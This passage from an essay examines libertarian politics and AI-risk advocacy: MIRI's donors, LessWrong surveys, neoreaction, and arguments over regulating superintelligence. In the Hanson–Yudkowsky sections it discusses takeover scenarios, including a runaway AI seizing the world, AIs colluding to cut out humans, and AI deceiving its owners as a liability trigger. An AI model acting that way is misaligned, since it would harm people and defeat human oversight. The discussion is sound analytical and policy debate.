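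In June 2014 Vitalik Buterin received a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 over two years to work on their own projects instead of attending university. He had already published his design for Ethereum and left university in Canada. The fellowship supported a young libertarian with promising software, and had no particular connection with AI.

DeepMind was a much more important investment. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the safety of the first powerful AI, was starting the company in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Summit of August 2010, partly because they hoped to meet Thiel, who gave a party for the speakers. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and knew that Thiel played. By his account, he talked to Thiel that evening about why the bishop and the knight are so evenly balanced instead of pitching the company,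 and Thiel invited the founders back the next day. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, reportedly invested about £1.4 million, then worth more than $2 million. Tallinn was another early investor.

Thiel therefore seems to have put more into DeepMind in a single investment than he gave MIRI in all the years he supported it. DeepMind's founders took the danger of powerful AI seriously but were still trying to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when few investors would consider such a company. If so, MIRI, which Thiel funded to prevent a disaster, also helped start the race it was worried about.

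When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced $1 billion in pledges and named Thiel as one of its backers, together with Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and several companies. OpenAI did not say how much each had promised, and it later put the donations it had received at about $130 million. The announcement is good evidence that Thiel was willing to support a non-profit AI laboratory in 2015, but it does not show how much he paid.

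### Who replaced Thiel

By then Thiel had stopped giving to MIRI. An older version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists supporters who "have given since 2015", ranked by the amount they gave. The Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000 would have put it third, but it isn't listed, so its last gift must have come before 2015. A speaker's biography from about that time, posted online by SMU, a university in Dallas, still describes Thiel as funding the Singularity Institute, but the biography hadn't been updated, since the institute had dropped that name in 2013.

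The largest replacement funder was an unlikely one, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which Karnofsky went on to help found. It became a major funder in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. In October 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years, more than twice Thiel's total, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million over two years.

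Cryptocurrency was the other new source. Prices rose steeply in 2017, and MIRI's revenue went from $2.4 million in 2016 to $5.9 million. In 2021, after another rise, it reached $25.6 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, at the head of its list of the largest donors, ahead of Open Philanthropy. Buterin comes third. These are the main donors whom MIRI names, with what they have said or done about politics:

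| Donor | Given to MIRI by April 2026 | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a large donor to Democrats |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Called himself a cautious anarcho-capitalist in Harper's Magazine |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | Distributes mainly Tallinn's money |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | No declared party; supports government limits on AI |
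| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Thiel wrote as a libertarian in 2009 |

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is almost Thiel's political opposite. In 2016 he pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump, whom Thiel had endorsed at the Republican convention. Tallinn's gifts now exceed Thiel's by $4,447. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused, which a strict libertarian would have trouble endorsing.

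The politics of the anonymous investors are unknown. Libertarians were probably more common among early buyers of Ethereum than among the general public, but many people bought it only to make money. Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems and gave MIRI $773,137, has also said little publicly about government.

After 2021, donations fell sharply, and MIRI relied largely on its reserves. Its revenue in 2024 was $1.5 million, against expenses of $6.5 million. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Moskovitz personally, about six times what Thiel gave in total, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

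### Did the recipients share the donor's politics?

Thiel paid for the institute to continue, but his money is unlikely to be the source of its views, which were largely settled before his first gift. Yudkowsky already distrusted government in 2001. In 2004, more than a year before that gift, he published his plan for "coherent extrapolated volition", which was far from libertarian.

A patron can still shape a movement by choosing which parts of it survive. In 2006 the institute needed a few hundred thousand dollars to hire staff and hold a conference, and Thiel was one of the few rich people who would consider giving it. A group with similar fears about AI but a plan for strict public regulation might not have appealed to him. This is the most plausible way his politics could have mattered, but it remains a guess, because no such group seems to have been looking for money in Silicon Valley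 at the time.

It is also unclear how much AI meant to Thiel. The biography at SMU says that his foundation "promotes freedom in all its forms", and mentions the institute's AI research soon after the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build settlements at sea. Thiel, or whoever wrote the biography, saw AI research as part of a libertarian programme, or at least presented it that way. But the sums that went to MIRI were modest by his standards. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* records $35.8 million in charitable disbursements from 2011 to 2014. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation*, he gave $3.5 million to anti-ageing research, more than double MIRI's total. By 2019 the foundation's president was Blake Masters, whose blog had combined libertarian politics with a warning of extinction, but its gifts to MIRI did not resume.

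MIRI became friendlier to government action after Thiel, a libertarian donor, left and a Democratic one arrived. By 2024 it was calling for an international agreement to halt progress towards superhuman AI. The rapid progress of AI after 2020 is a simpler explanation for this change than the donors' politics. The donors who arrived after Thiel did not agree with one another about politics, and the most generous of them in 2021 were holders of cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy had also paid for research that it doubted.

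A gift is better evidence of the donor's worries than of the recipient's politics. Judged by his giving, Buterin fits the 2015 label "apocalyptic libertarian" better now than he did then. He treated Frank's question about Skynet as a joke, but he has since given MIRI more than three times as much as Thiel did.

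## How libertarian were the people who feared AI?

MIRI's large donors were few, and several never explained their politics. The evidence is better for LessWrong's readers, who have answered survey questions about their politics since 2009. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote on the site as "Yvain", ran the first five surveys, and volunteers have run them on and off since.

These are the results of seven surveys. The shares are percentages of usable answers, except for 2011 to 2014, where they are percentages of all respondents.

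| Year | Respondents | How people answered | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | Labels, with many write-ins | 45.0 | 38.4 | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | Five labels with examples | 32.3 | 34.5 | 26.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Same | 30.3 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Same | 26.7 | 35.5 | 30.7 | 3.9 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Same, but "socialist" became "social democratic" | 25.2 | 27.7 | 38.9 | 4.5 |
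| 2022 | 186 | Longer list, with write-ins | 33.9 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 558 | Longer list, no write-ins | 25.2 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 2.0 |

Libertarians were the largest group twice but never made up half of the total. A LessWrong reader complained about the Harper's headline, saying that liberals were the largest group and that socialists were about as numerous as libertarians. The reader was right about 2012 and 2013. If anything, the complaint understated the case, because liberals and socialists together outnumbered libertarians by about five to two in 2013.

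The political labels in the LessWrong surveys can mislead. In *Survey Results* (2009), Alexander could use only 138 answers about politics, because some people refused to pick a party and sent in manifestos. From 2011 each label came with an example. "Libertarian" meant something like the American Libertarian Party, and "socialist" meant something like Scandinavia, with high taxes and a lot of redistribution, so a LessWrong "socialist" did not necessarily want the state to own the factories. When Alexander changed "socialist" to "social democratic" in 2014 but kept the same description, about eight percentage points moved from "liberal" to the new label. One self-described libertarian socialist had chosen "socialist" in 2011 only because the examples made it clear that "libertarian" had its American meaning.

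### Where the early libertarians went

The libertarian share of LessWrong survey respondents fell from 45 percent in 2009 to 25 percent in 2014, most likely because newcomers with other politics diluted the original group, rather than because libertarians changed their views. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, which had a fairly libertarian audience. People who had been around since those days made up 28 percent of respondents in *2011 Survey Results* and only 14 percent three years later, while the share who had arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction rose from 18 to 26 percent. The number of libertarians barely changed over those three years, from 352 to 379, though turnover was high and these were not all the same people.

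Libertarians came first again in *2022 Survey Results*, by 56 people to 45. That survey was small, and its organiser later suspected that letting people write in their own answers had split the vote. He removed the write-in option the following year, and liberals led again. Even in 2022, liberals, social democrats and socialists together made up half of those who answered. The surveys have continued, and the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open into January 2026.

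### The 2013 survey up close

The 2013 survey is the best one to examine in detail because it was the largest of the seven and came out a year before the Harper's article. Besides the five labels, it had a second politics question with a longer list and room to write in an answer. About a quarter of respondents skipped this question. Progressives were the largest group, with 206 people, followed by 154 social democrats and 142 left-libertarians. Forty people (2.4 percent) called themselves reactionaries, and 42 (2.6 percent) were futarchists.

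Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposal for government by prediction market. Voters, through their representatives, would decide how to measure national welfare, and people would then bet on which policies would raise it. The government would have to adopt whichever policy the market favoured. The idea is typical of LessWrong in treating politics as a forecasting problem, but it isn't libertarian. Hanson has pointed out that it could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters asked for.

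"Left-libertarian" is also ambiguous. Some people use it for a kind of anarchism. Alexander, who has applied it to himself, means someone who wants both free markets and a safety net, with the government dealing with social problems through taxes and subsidies where it can. In 2014, when the longer list included both terms, 192 people chose "left-libertarian" and 164 chose "libertarian". So the more popular of the two labels was the one that, at least as Alexander uses it, allows for a welfare state.

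The answers about policy point the same way. In 2014, respondents averaged 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that taxes should be higher. Support for a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, averaged 3.9. In 2012, 476 respondents reported scores from the Political Compass, an online test that measures economic and social views separately from -10 to 10. They averaged -2.4 on the economic scale, which is left of centre, and -5 on the social scale, which is strongly against authority. They could have passed for libertarians on drugs, sex and free speech, but on taxes they were closer to the American centre-left. In 2013, respondents included 226 registered Democrats, 58 Republicans and 31 members of the Libertarian Party.

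### Over-represented, but by how much?

Judging by two national surveys, libertarians were still between two and four times as common on LessWrong as in the United States, where just over half of the 2013 respondents lived. *In Search of Libertarians in America* (Jones, Cox and Navarro-Rivera, 2013) scored a national sample of adults on nine questions about national security, the economy and personal liberty, and classed 7 percent as consistent libertarians and another 15 percent as leaning that way. In 2014, the Pew Research Center used a test closer to LessWrong's. It asked people whether the word "libertarian" described them, and 11 percent said yes and also knew what it meant.

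Some of that gap reflects demographics rather than concern about AI. Jones and colleagues found that 68 percent of American libertarians were men and 94 percent were white, and that they were younger than average. LessWrong's respondents in 2013 were 89 percent male and mostly white, with an average age of 27, and nearly a third did practical work with computers. A site about chess or programming languages with the same readers would probably have had plenty of libertarians too. Comparing LessWrong's respondents with young male programmers would be fairer and would show a smaller gap.

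LessWrong's politics were unusual mainly for the lack of conservatives. About 38 percent of Americans called themselves conservative in Gallup's polling for 2013, compared with 4 percent of LessWrong respondents. One commenter on the Harper's article noticed that no journalist had remarked on this.

### Did the libertarians fear AI more?

All of this describes LessWrong's readers, who are not the same group as the people who feared AI. Every year from 2011 to 2014, survey respondents most often chose an engineered pandemic as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. Between 13.5 and 16.5 percent chose "unfriendly AI." Most respondents therefore did not see AI as the main danger, though these figures understate the worry, because someone could fear AI a great deal and still rank a pandemic higher.

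The published results don't include a table of politics against fear of AI. The closest is an analysis of 822 respondents that a reader posted under the 2011 results. The reader measured involvement by combining how long people had been in the community, how much of Yudkowsky's main series of essays they had read, and how many votes their posts and comments had received. More involved people were more likely both to be libertarian and to pick AI as the top danger, which fits the phrase "apocalyptic libertarians."

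The reader then looked at the three signs separately: time in the community, essays and votes. The link with libertarianism came almost entirely from time in the community. When the reader used only essays and votes, that link disappeared, but the link with fear of AI remained. People who had read the essays and taken part in the discussions tended to worry about AI whatever their politics, while the libertarians tended to be people who had arrived early. The two views overlapped because the same blog had attracted both groups, which is fairly good evidence against the idea that one view leads to the other.

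Respondents to the 2014 survey also rated MIRI's mission from 1 to 5, and Alexander's collaborator Ozy calculated how strongly these ratings correlated with their other answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Approval of the mission had a correlation of 0.29 with expecting drugs that let people live for a thousand years, and 0.26 with believing the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had championed. The strongest political correlation was with support for a basic income, at 0.11. That is tiny, and some libertarians like a basic income, but it is hardly a sign of hostility to the state. Ozy listed correlations down to about 0.1, and none was between MIRI's mission and views on taxes or the minimum wage, so any such link must have been very weak.

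Other futurist interests were not especially libertarian either. In the 2016 survey, libertarians were only slightly more interested in cryonics than liberals and social democrats were, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. Conservatives and communists were the least interested.

### Effective altruists and technology founders

By the later 2010s, much of the money and staff for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement well to the left of LessWrong. In the movement's 2024 survey, 70 percent of respondents placed themselves on the left, 12 percent in the centre and 4.5 percent on the right. Another 7.3 percent called themselves libertarian, about the same share that Jones and colleagues found among Americans.

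Effective altruists may have mattered even earlier. In the 2013 LessWrong survey, respondents who identified with the movement and reported their giving gave an average of $800 a year to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality, compared with $53 for the others. A few very large gifts probably account for much of the difference, since at least three-quarters of all respondents gave nothing. Still, it suggests that the readers who paid to prevent an AI disaster were mostly not the libertarian old guard.

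Most of Silicon Valley's business elite had no connection with LessWrong. The best study of its politics is *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), by the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein. They surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies, and compared them with campaign donors and the general public. One item described a society close to the textbook minimal state, where the government provides only defence and police and leaves people alone to earn what they can. Only about 24 percent of the technology founders said they would like to live in such a society, while a clear majority of Republican donors said they would.

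The founders were mostly Democrats. About four in five supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and they were liberal on social questions, trade and immigration. The big exception was regulation, on which they sounded much more like Republican donors. They wanted it to be easier to fire workers, disliked rules for new kinds of business, and hoped unions would lose influence.

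Founders' hostility to regulation seems to come partly from the kind of person who goes into technology, and not only from having to deal with regulators and unions. To test whether self-interest explained the attitude, Broockman and colleagues also surveyed Stanford undergraduates, and found that computer science students were already more hostile to regulation than biology students. This hostility matters more for AI than whether founders are libertarian overall, because someone can want generous welfare and still oppose licensing for AI laboratories. Calling that person a libertarian is wrong, but the label does describe the part of their politics that affects AI.

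### Readers and leaders

Surveys of readers can miss a community's most important members. Anyone could take the LessWrong survey, and nearly half of the 2013 respondents had never posted anything. Only 105 had attended the kind of full rationality workshop that Harper's described. Alexander also knew people who had built their lives around the community but never took the survey.

The respondents may also have been more interested in politics than the guests Frank met at the workshop. In the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four*, more than half of the 1,692 people who rated that interest chose 4 or 5 out of 5.

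The leaders' descriptions of their own politics are more libertarian than the survey averages, as the commenter suspected. Yudkowsky, Thiel, Buterin and Alexander have all described themselves as libertarians of some kind. But Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did more than any other to spread the worry, was not a libertarian, and Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who began warning the public about AI in 2023, has called himself a socialist. The libertarian leaders were concentrated in the small Californian circle that was first to worry about AI. Once the worry spread to universities and large laboratories, its best-known advocates had no common politics.

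### Neoreaction

Critics have often connected the rationalists with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement further from the mainstream than libertarianism. Its members include former libertarians, and it is associated with the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Yarvin had read libertarian economists such as Mises and came to think that their programme could never win in a democracy, because the officials, professors and journalists who shape opinion all gain from a larger state. He therefore proposed abandoning voting and having small sovereign corporations run territories for profit. Each would have a chief executive who answered to shareholders, and unhappy residents could move to a competitor.

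The scheme keeps the libertarian idea of exit but drops most other libertarian ideas. The company could withdraw any right its residents had, and only the fear of losing customers would restrain it. The scheme works only if residents can leave, and a ruler with an army could use it to stop them.

Some of Yarvin's early readers came from Overcoming Bias, where he left comments. He attacked futarchy on his blog and debated it with Hanson at a Foresight Institute conference in January 2010. Some LessWrong readers found him fresh because he wrote at great length and argued for conclusions that nobody else would defend, but few of them became followers. In the 2012 survey, 30 people chose "reactionary" on one politics question and 19 called themselves "Moldbuggian" on another. Respondents included 40 reactionaries in 2013, 29 neoreactionaries (1.9 percent) in 2014, and six reactionaries in 2023.

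The label probably understates the sympathy for some of the movement's ideas. The 2013 survey asked for opinions of "human biodiversity", a term for the belief, held by many neoreactionaries, that races differ genetically in abilities and behaviour. The average was 2.7 out of 5, below the midpoint and well below feminism's 3.8, but at least a quarter of those who answered gave it a 4 or a 5. Outsiders could therefore find such views on the site, although most readers didn't share them.

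Michael Anissimov is the clearest personal link between the Singularity Institute, MIRI's predecessor, and neoreaction. He was the institute's media director and helped to publicise the Singularity Summits. After leaving, he co-founded a neoreactionary blog in 2013 called *More Right*, a play on LessWrong's name, and argued for a return to monarchy and traditional hierarchy. When TechCrunch ran an article that year about "geeks for monarchy", Yudkowsky replied that *More Right* was not an offshoot of LessWrong and that his own community was firmly in favour of the Enlightenment. There is no sign that the institute adopted Anissimov's politics.

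The longest rebuttal also came from a rationalist. In March 2013, Alexander summarised the reactionary case on his blog as persuasively as he could, and in October he answered it in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013). He argued that by most measures life had become safer and better as societies became more liberal, and that traditional kings had been far from secure, facing repeated rebellions and wars of succession. He also compared the two realms of Leopold II, which present a serious problem for the theory that owners will look after their property. Leopold was an ordinary monarch in Belgium, where a constitution limited him, but in the Congo, which he owned and ran for profit, his agents killed and mutilated people on an enormous scale.

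Alexander may have been more sympathetic to neoreaction in private. In 2021 a former acquaintance published a 2014 email attributed to him, whose writer thought neoreactionaries had some valuable insights amid a great deal of rubbish. The email may help explain why critics think the rationalists gave the movement more attention than it deserved, though it doesn't weaken the arguments in the FAQ.

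Thiel's link to Yarvin was financial, at least at first. In 2013 Yarvin co-founded Tlon, a company that developed Urbit, a system meant to let people run their own servers instead of relying on large internet companies. Thiel's Founders Fund was an early investor. Urbit appeals to people who dislike central control, so an investor could back it without wanting a monarchy. The two men also knew each other socially. In a message that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin said he had watched the 2016 election at Thiel's house and called Thiel "fully enlightened". Thiel has not described himself as a neoreactionary.

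None of this made neoreaction a movement against dangerous AI. Nick Land, the British philosopher who gave it the name "Dark Enlightenment", looked forward to machine intelligence escaping human control. Yarvin later argued in his essay *There Is No AI Risk* that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, so even a very clever machine could not take over the world.

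## Do libertarian principles allow restrictions on dangerous AI?

Almost all libertarians allow force against murder and theft, and most allow it against someone who is about to commit either. Building a powerful AI is a harder case, because the builder means no harm and nobody may get hurt. Whether a libertarian can consistently want to restrict it depends partly on how the danger would arise, which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about on their shared blog in late 2008.

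### One machine or many

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and go public only when it could undercut most of the world's industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand in 1968. Engelbart had hoped that computer tools would help his team build better ones, but he lost most of his funding a few years later, and his team did not take over any industry. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

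He expected AI to develop in the same way. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander recalls that Hanson thought the change would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It could still be fast, since Hanson thought world growth might become a hundred or a thousand times faster within several years. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with many firms copying one another and no single project far ahead.

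Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead through "foom", his word for runaway self-improvement. In Hanson's summary, it might go from weak and unnoticed to ruling the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky used made-up numbers to illustrate the system's choice at that point: sharing its technology and trading might get it 10 units of whatever it wanted, while taking over the universe might get it 1,000. He thought it would take over unless its designers had made it care about people.

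Trusting markets makes sense in Hanson's forecast because no firm is strong enough to take what it wants, so each does better by trading. Hanson observed in *Total Tech Wars* that most conflicts in modern society happen "within systems of peace and property", where winners rarely do others much harm. Firms afraid of losing a race could buy shares in their rivals. In Yudkowsky's forecast, the strongest party doesn't need anyone's labour, no court can make it keep a contract, and competition can't restrain it because it has already won.

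The two also disagreed about a world with many superhuman AIs. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily agree to cut out the slow humans, who would have nothing to offer. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace with one another, and would not want to endanger those rights by robbing people. This is probably the best argument for trusting markets with superhuman machines, but there are bad precedents. European settlers, for example, kept careful title deeds among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived on it.

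Even under his own forecast, Hanson did not want to leave everything to the developers. He compared a new AI to a pit bull, which people should be allowed to raise only if they can pay for any harm it does to the neighbours. Developers would need insurance, and nervous insurers would insist on tests. He also saw "some grounds for wider regulation", because the makers of an extremely destructive AI might collect most of the gains from success and bear only part of the losses from failure. He thought that if most AI researchers had agreed with Yudkowsky, AI would probably be "severely regulated, like nukes today". So he disagreed with Yudkowsky much more about the forecast than about what would follow from it.

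Yudkowsky's hopes were much less libertarian than Hanson's. He wanted the future to have some global rules that nobody could break, and thought that a "singleton", the single world authority Bostrom had described, might provide them. Otherwise, he thought, rival powers would waste the universe's resources on defence, and nobody could stop a sadist who owned a distant star system. In the comments under his post *Singletons Rule OK*, a reader called Chris replied that "any government with absolute power terrifies me absolutely" and preferred a world of contending powers, even with many casualties. Yudkowsky answered that Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts applies to humans, and that designers could build an AI without that weakness. But he admitted that trusting the people who set up the AI would not be simple, which was much of what Chris feared.

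Neither man foresaw the kind of AI that arrived. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and Yudkowsky insisted that he was not using neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of raw text. But Hanson had also said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humans already know, and the text supplies that.

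So far the industry looks more like Hanson's forecast, with several large companies hiring one another's staff and buying the same chips. That offers limited comfort to believers in the market, because a cautious firm falls behind when many are racing, as Vinge warned in 1993.

### When may people forbid a risk?

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known libertarian account of risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974). He needed one to justify having any state at all. He imagined a society without government, in which one private protection agency comes to dominate a territory. A few independents still insist on catching and punishing wrongdoers themselves. They have attacked nobody, but they might punish the innocent. Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a discussion of the book, identified such risky acts as the crucial cases in Nozick's dispute with anarchists.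 If the agency may stop the independents because of the risk, a minimal state can arise without violating anyone's rights.

Nozick asked why people should not be free to harm others as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. One reason he gave was that if anyone could break your arm for a fee, people would live in fear of it, and those who were never hurt would not be compensated for their fear. Another was that compensation only makes up the victim's loss, whereas someone who could have refused beforehand might have bargained for a share of the gain. Both reasons apply to an AI that might kill people, and it would also be impossible to compensate anyone it killed.

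But banning every risk that others have not accepted would stop people from driving cars or flying planes. Nozick thought a society could hardly be free if it forbade people to impose any risk of harm they could not afford to compensate, but he also wondered how anyone could be allowed to impose such risks. His compromise was that people may forbid an act that is dangerous enough, but must compensate those they stop for the disadvantage this causes. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive may never have hurt anyone, so the people made safer by the ban owe that person something, such as help with taxi fares. The duty covers ordinary activities that matter in most people's lives, so it does not extend to someone who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers.

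Training a superintelligence seems closer to the roulette than to the driving, because nobody's ordinary life depends on being allowed to do it. By Nozick's rule, a company would be owed little compensation for giving it up. A clinic or small business that lost AI tools it already relied on would have a much stronger claim, so a narrow ban is easier to justify than a broad one.

Nozick also discussed acts that are harmless unless someone later decides to do wrong. He suggested that nobody may forbid such an act just because it might lead to wrongdoing, unless the person doing it is already planning the later wrong. This would give some protection to a company that publishes a model which a terrorist might misuse, but not to one whose AI could escape control and kill people without any further human crime. A follower of Nozick could therefore oppose limits on sharing AI models and still support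 a ban on building superintelligence.

Nozick gave no figure for how probable a harm has to be to justify restrictions, and probability is what people disagree about most in the case of AI. He also left open whether people may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". His view of what force may be used for changed over time. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate" and accepted taxes and laws for shared public purposes, but he later moved back towards it. According to Mack, in *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held in 2001 that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights not to be interfered with. On that view, the threat to people's lives could justify restricting AI, but the loss of jobs could not.

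Many libertarians would not go even this far. The anarcho-capitalist Murray Rothbard thought that people may use force only against an open attack or an immediate threat of one, and complained that if mere risk could justify coercion, there would be no limit to it. Warren (2026) finds in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's argument fails at every step. If Warren is right, people may still have a right to defend themselves against a reckless laboratory, but the state has no special right to do it for them. Rothbard's rule is weakest in this case because it relies on courts to punish the first injury and so deter others, which they could not do if the first injury killed everyone.

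### What liability can and cannot do

Libertarians usually prefer liability to regulation. Under liability, the state doesn't tell a factory how to operate, but the factory has to pay for any damage it causes. This gives its owners a reason to be careful, but it works only if they can pay.

In a hypothetical case, a company worth $1 trillion is considering an AI project with a 1 percent chance of causing $1,000 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 trillion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it counts only 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is a thousandth of the expected harm. If the project promises a profit of $100 billion, the company will go ahead.

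The company will also spend too little on safety. If a $50 billion precaution would halve the risk, it would save the world an expected $5 trillion, a hundred times its cost, but the company only $5 billion. A manager who answered only to shareholders would refuse to pay for it.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their shares but not their other assets. Rothbard thought this an unjustified privilege where the victims had never agreed to deal with the company. But abolishing it would change little here, because the shareholders' other assets would not cover $1,000 trillion in damages either. Compulsory insurance, which Hanson proposes for pit bulls, would work better for disasters of moderate size. In this case a fair premium would be $10 trillion, ten times the value of the company, and no insurer could honour the policy, since the harm exceeds eight years of world output.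 An insurer could sell cover against extinction cheaply, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

A company would therefore have to pay people before the disaster. Ten trillion dollars comes to about $1,200 for each person alive, and a company that really expected AI to make everyone rich might try to borrow it. But people would disagree about the size of the risk, and some would refuse to accept it at any price. If everyone has a right to refuse, one person could block the project, so a market that respected everyone's rights would have much the same result as a ban.

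Courts could also make companies pay more for smaller accidents. In 2023 Hanson suggested multiplying the damages for each warning sign present, such as an AI having deceived its owners. This would give companies a reason to care about near misses while they could still pay the damages, and it would not require a licensing office. It depends on a near miss happening before the catastrophe, which is more likely under Hanson's forecast than under Yudkowsky's.

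### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued more generally for controls that libertarians find alarming. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributed this to luck.

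Bostrom's main example is nuclear fission. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would still have got out. In the version Bostrom called optimistic, there were informers, police raids on homes and executions on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

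The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between countries, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy everything. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

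Bostrom considered four remedies: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. The Next Web (2019) called the list "terrifying". Bostrom thought the first two were poor general solutions. A few dangerous inventions can be delayed, but stopping all research would be costly and close to impossible, and changing most people's motives would still leave the few who want destruction. That left policing and governance. To illustrate the policing, he described an ironically named "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear round the neck.

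Bostrom did not recommend building this system. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argued that it gives one reason for surveillance and world governance, to be weighed against other considerations, including the danger of tyranny. His proposals were milder, such as having a few closely watched companies make synthetic DNA to order, and using peacetime to improve ways of settling international disputes. Critics often miss this distinction, and Peter Thiel has since cited the paper as a sign of where fear of technology leads.

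The main libertarian objection is that the remedy may itself be catastrophic. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in 2008 in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan noted that the rulers of past totalitarian states eventually died, and that their successors could see freer and richer countries abroad. A world government would have no such neighbours, and new technology might solve its problem of succession. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a global totalitarian state would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. These are guesses, but they show that moving to a single government could itself be an existential risk.

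Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also warned against relying too heavily on governance, and doubted that technology was moving the world towards "easy nukes". His objection has less force against controls on AI if only a few companies with enormous data centres can build dangerous AI, because governments could then inspect the data centres and leave people's homes alone. If an ordinary computer ever became powerful enough to build it, enforcing a ban would require something much closer to the freedom tag.

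### Yudkowsky's case for a halt

Yudkowsky wants governments to act while AI still depends on those data centres. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for Time, he rejected a six-month pause as far too short and suggested that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented a treaty proposal based on MIRI's research. Under the treaty, an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research.

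Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, tries to reconcile this with his libertarian sympathies. He begins with a remark he read as a child, by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, that all tax revenue comes from "holding a gun to somebody's head". He still thinks that government rests on violence, and concedes that his treaty is "an invocation of force". But he argues that in a well-run state, people can learn the rules and stay safe by obeying them. Lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He expects his "fellow old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians" to roll their eyes at this, and they would have a point, since, as he admits, a wicked law can be perfectly predictable.

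Yudkowsky has a better argument, based on how far a danger spreads. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the choice to them and the company. If it can kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, he thinks cities and countries should try different laws and let people choose where to live. But a superintelligence "kills people standing on the other side of the planet", so nobody can escape it by moving. He thus takes the libertarian idea of exit seriously and explains why it fails in this case. His argument is also close to Nozick's view, because the justification for force is a threat to people who never agreed to the risk.

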